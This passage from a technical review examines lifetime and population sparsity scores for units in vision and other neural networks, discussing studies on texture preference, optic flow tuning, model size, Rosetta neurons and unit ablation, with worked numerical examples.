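In another version of AlexNet, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output never reaches exactly zero, and both sparsity and M were much lower. This is weaker evidence than the penalty experiments, because the sigmoid network also needed batch normalization to train successfully, so the two networks differed in more than their sparsity.

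The researchers also tested whether the preference arises because units in higher layers respond to larger areas of the image, which might contain more texture. They built networks in which units in neighboring layers covered areas of the same size, and the higher layer still had the larger M. Familiarity with natural images did not fully explain the preference either, since two small models trained only on the noise images still had a preference for textures in their higher layers, though a weaker one.

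These correlations describe whole layers and do not show what an individual unit prefers. When the researchers plotted each unit's M against its lifetime sparsity, units with low sparsity clustered around an M of zero, while highly sparse units spread widely in both directions. More of the highly sparse units preferred textures, but many preferred noise. High lifetime sparsity in these models is therefore a sign that a unit may have a strong preference, but it does not indicate which images the unit prefers.

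A higher M also did not predict better recognition. Classification accuracy fell as M rose in the experiment on AlexNet's second layer, and stayed about the same over a wide range of M in the experiment on the fourth layer.

### How a threshold could produce the link

Some of the correlation between sparsity and M may be arithmetic. Suppose one unit's weighted sum is 4 for a texture image and 3 for the matching noise, and these values are reversed for a second unit. The network subtracts a fixed amount from each sum and then applies a ReLU. The last column of the table gives the mean M for a layer with 60% of its units of the first kind and 40% of the second.

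| Amount subtracted | Responses of a texture-preferring unit | Its M | M of a noise-preferring unit | Mean M of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 3 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The mean M becomes seven times as large, although no unit has changed its preference. Subtracting more before a ReLU also raises lifetime sparsity, as the earlier example of rectified noise with different biases showed. A higher threshold therefore raises both mean M and lifetime sparsity in the layer, while pushing individual units towards both extremes.

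A network can reduce a penalty on its responses by lowering its biases, so the penalty in AlexNet may have amplified a preference that the layer already had. This would also fit the results for networks with random weights, which were similarly sparse but showed no preference for textures in their higher layers. If half the units in a layer prefer textures and half prefer noise, the mean M is zero at any threshold. Counting the units that prefer textures, instead of averaging M, would help distinguish amplification from a change in what the units prefer.

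### Similar sparsity, different tuning

Networks can have similar lifetime and population sparsity but very different tuning. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compared models with recordings from MSTd, a macaque brain area that responds to optic flow (the pattern of visual motion an animal sees as it moves). The researchers trained convolutional and fully connected networks to estimate an observer's movement and rotation from 6,030 simulated flow patterns.

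They also tested a model based on non-negative matrix factorization, the method for which Hoyer introduced his ratio. This model instead learns a set of motion patterns and adds them together to reconstruct the responses of 9,000 simulated neurons in MT, an area that supplies MSTd with motion information.

The convolutional networks and the factorization model had similar, moderate lifetime and population sparsity scores, which would not have predicted two differences between them. The factorization model's tuning was closer to that of MSTd neurons in almost every analysis. It was also much worse at estimating movement, with translation errors about twice those of the least accurate convolutional networks.

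The factorization model's advantage was in the wider pattern of preferences and tuning widths, but the basic convolutional network was closer to the macaque recordings in the proportions of neurons that preferred movement near the forward-backward and vertical axes. In the recordings, 7% of neurons preferred movement within 30 degrees of the forward-backward axis, and 25% within 30 degrees of the vertical. The proportions were 8% and 25% in the basic convolutional network, and 0.4% and 44% in the factorization model.

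The two fully connected networks were considerably sparser than the other models, but their tuning was no closer to that of MSTd neurons. Some of the networks' units responded to only one flow pattern, while MSTd neurons are usually more broadly tuned.

A convolutional network with a penalty on its weights, instead of its responses, also had moderate sparsity scores, but its units were only weakly tuned to the direction of movement. The researchers measured this tuning with an index similar to the one for orientation. The median was 0.53 in the basic convolutional network and 0.55 in the factorization model, while the macaque mean was 0.48. In the network with penalized weights, the confidence interval for the median ran from 0.03 to 0.10. Sparsity and tuning were measured on different sets of flow patterns, so this is not a strict comparison, but it shows that moderate lifetime sparsity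 on one set did not guarantee clear direction tuning on another.

The penalty on the weights also left 98% of the units in that network's last hidden layer dead, compared with 7% in the basic network and none in the factorization model. If the researchers had included the dead units in the rows, 1 − a for population sparsity would have been at least 0.98. The moderate score is consistent with their rule of excluding dead units from most analyses. When dead units are excluded, however, similar scores can describe about 200 live units out of 9,770 in one network and about 2,400 out of 2,631 in another.

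The researchers chose the penalty strengths that gave the most accurate estimates of movement. A network trained for sparser responses, even if its estimates were less accurate, might still develop tuning more like that of MSTd.

### Scores that follow from size or a target

Two networks trained on the same images can also differ in sparsity because one has more units. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) varied the number of units in a model of handwritten digits. The model turns each image into firing rates, generates random spikes at those rates, and learns to reconstruct the image from the spike counts. Its training objective also discourages unnecessary spikes.

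The researchers trained versions with 2 to 2,048 units and found that the Treves-Rolls lifetime score rose with the number of units. The correction for sample size cannot explain this, because it depends on the number of images, not the number of units. The score probably rose because two units must both help describe most digits, while each of 2,048 units can specialize in features that only some digits have.

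Reconstructions also improved as the number of units grew. A second network identified the digit from the accumulating spikes, and its uncertainty fell faster when the first network had more units. Plotting either result against sparsity would therefore produce a strong correlation, even if sparsity had no effect of its own. A fair test would compare models with the same number of units but different sparsity.

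Johnson and colleagues report the same trend for a second measure based on a threshold. But the formula they print gives the percentage of units whose response is above the threshold, so unless the formula is reversed, a rise in this measure would mean less sparsity. Their Treves-Rolls result is therefore safer to cite.

Researchers can also train networks toward a particular level of activity. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied small networks on two artificial, non-image tasks. One added mechanism, homeostasis, raises a unit's threshold if the unit is active for more than 12% of examples and lowers it if the unit is active for fewer. It improved performance on new examples more strongly and consistently than any other mechanism tested.

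If every unit reached this target, each would be silent for 88% of examples, so a lifetime score that counts silent examples would largely reflect the experimenter's setting. Homeostasis makes overactive units sparser but rarely active units less sparse, so the improvement is not evidence that sparser is always better. Leon also calculated the Hoyer ratio for each example and for each unit, giving blank rows a score of 1, which raises the population average.

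### Two units with the same scores

A sparsity score does not measure whether a unit responds to a recognizable kind of object. The example below compares two hypothetical units tested on the same eight photographs.

| Photograph | Unit X | Unit Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | 9 | 0 |
| Alarm clock | 8 | 0 |
| Wristwatch | 7 | 1 |
| Sunflower | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 9 |
| Owl | 0 | 8 |
| Staircase | 0 | 7 |
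| Canoe | 0 | 0 |

Unit X responds most strongly to three images of clocks and watches, while unit Y responds most strongly to images of a bus, an owl and a staircase. But each unit's eight responses, sorted by size, are 9, 8, 7, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both units therefore have a Treves-Rolls S of 0.68, a Hoyer ratio of 0.57, a Gini index of 0.625 and an excess kurtosis of −1.60. Their skewness, tail index and proportion of zeros would also be the same.

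A measure has to use information about the photographs to distinguish X from Y. One such measure is the average response to the three timepieces, which is 8 for X and 0.33 for Y.

Sparse units may still be easier to interpret on average, because training does not assign responses to images at random. However, networks trained on random labels or random pixels also develop sparse units.

### Judging what units respond to

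In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested whether units become easier to interpret as models grow. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units in separately trained models that respond to the same things. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model, split equally among the ImageNet categories, and passed them through a model trained to represent images, such as OpenCLIP or DINOv2.

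The researchers correlated every MLP unit in one model with every MLP unit in the other, using activations at the same positions in the same images. Two units counted as a match if each was the other's most correlated unit. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size, so the matching method alone is unlikely to explain the results in trained models.

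The number of matched units grew with model size, roughly in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The total rose from about 40,000 in the smallest vision models to 600,000 in the largest, a factor of 15. The number of matches would therefore rise by a factor of about four to seven, and the share of units with a match would fall to between a quarter and a little under half of its value in the smallest models.

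To assess interpretability, Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a multimodal model, to judge whether each unit responded to a single coherent visual feature. They gave the model the 20 images that activated the unit most strongly, along with maps of where in each image the unit was active. For each size of OpenCLIP, they tested five sets of 100 matched units and five comparable sets of unmatched units.

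In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of the matched units to be coherent and a smaller share of the unmatched units. The researchers tested the reliability of these judgments in a separate study, but they still describe the ratings as a proxy, best read as showing relative trends across populations of units. A rating of "coherent" for one unit is therefore weaker evidence than the difference between hundreds of matched and unmatched units.

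This result is about matched units and does not show that units with high lifetime sparsity are more interpretable. The study reports excess kurtosis only for language models, where it describes how strongly a unit's output weights align with each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. These values come from weights rather than responses, so they do not form a column of the response matrix. A direct test in vision would compare GPT-5.4's judgments with the same units' lifetime sparsity scores.

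### Why clean units need not be sparse

Dravid and colleagues explain the growing difference between matched and unmatched units with a model of limited capacity. They assume that a network represents more features than it has units, so many features must share units. The most important feature has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and importance falls as r^(−β), where r is the rank and β is greater than 1. For each feature, sᵣ measures how strongly the feature stands out from the others in the unit that represents it best. The network then chooses the values of sᵣ that maximize

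Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of units and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, a little more capacity must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any, so r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) must be the same for all of them. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. In a large network, r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

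If β is 2, for example, a network with four times as many units has a cutoff about twice as high. The sᵣ of a feature halfway to the old cutoff rises from 3 to about 15. Features that were already fairly clean become much cleaner, but the number of clean features only doubles, so they are a smaller share of the units. The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model therefore accounts for both trends, although it assumes that separately trained networks rank features in the same order of importance.

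A clean unit in this model need not have high lifetime sparsity, because a feature's importance depends partly on how often it occurs. Suppose one on/off unit detects only sky, which appears in 30% of images, and another responds to three unrelated things, each appearing independently in 1% of images. The sky unit has an S of 0.70, and the mixed unit has an S of 0.97. A judge would probably call the sky unit coherent and the mixed unit incoherent, whereas someone relying on sparsity might expect the reverse.

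Judgments based on the images that activate a unit most strongly can also be misleading. Twenty images are 0.04% of a set of 50,000, so a unit could respond moderately to thousands of unrelated images that the judge never sees. Lifetime sparsity is calculated from the unit's responses to all 50,000.

Dravid and colleagues provide an example from language models. They chose two units that both activated on JavaScript code, one matched and one unmatched, and used each to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. They scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of the selected code that was JavaScript with the share of the JavaScript that was selected. The matched unit scored 0.98 out of 1, while the unmatched one scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. Examples suggested that the unmatched unit also responded to other web languages.

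*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human judges instead. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models, units in larger models, or in models trained on more data, were no easier to interpret. This is compatible with the later study, because the average over all units can stay the same while a shrinking share of matched units becomes clearer and the rest become less clear.

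The comparison was between models, so it does not show whether sparse units are easier for people to interpret. A test of that would need to choose the weakly activating images carefully, because a sparse ReLU unit may output zero for thousands of images, any of which could serve as its weakest. A less sparse unit may have a few images that suppress it most, and these can share a feature, as they do for many of the non-sparse neurons in V1 and V4. The weakest images could then help participants more with the less sparse unit.

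### Removing units

Removing a unit, usually by setting its output to zero, tests whether the network relies on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity for one class of images was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when they removed it. Their selectivity index used class labels, so it was not a sparsity score, but lifetime sparsity does limit how much removing a unit can matter. Setting a ReLU unit to zero has no effect on images for which its output is already zero, so removing a unit that is on for 1% of images can change the network's answer for at most 1% of them. Removing a unit that is essential for recognizing one of 1,000 equally common categories, and irrelevant to the others, can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Researchers should therefore also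 report accuracy on the images that activate the unit. They should also try replacing the unit's output with its average instead of zero, since the two methods gave very different results for the largest activations in CLIP.
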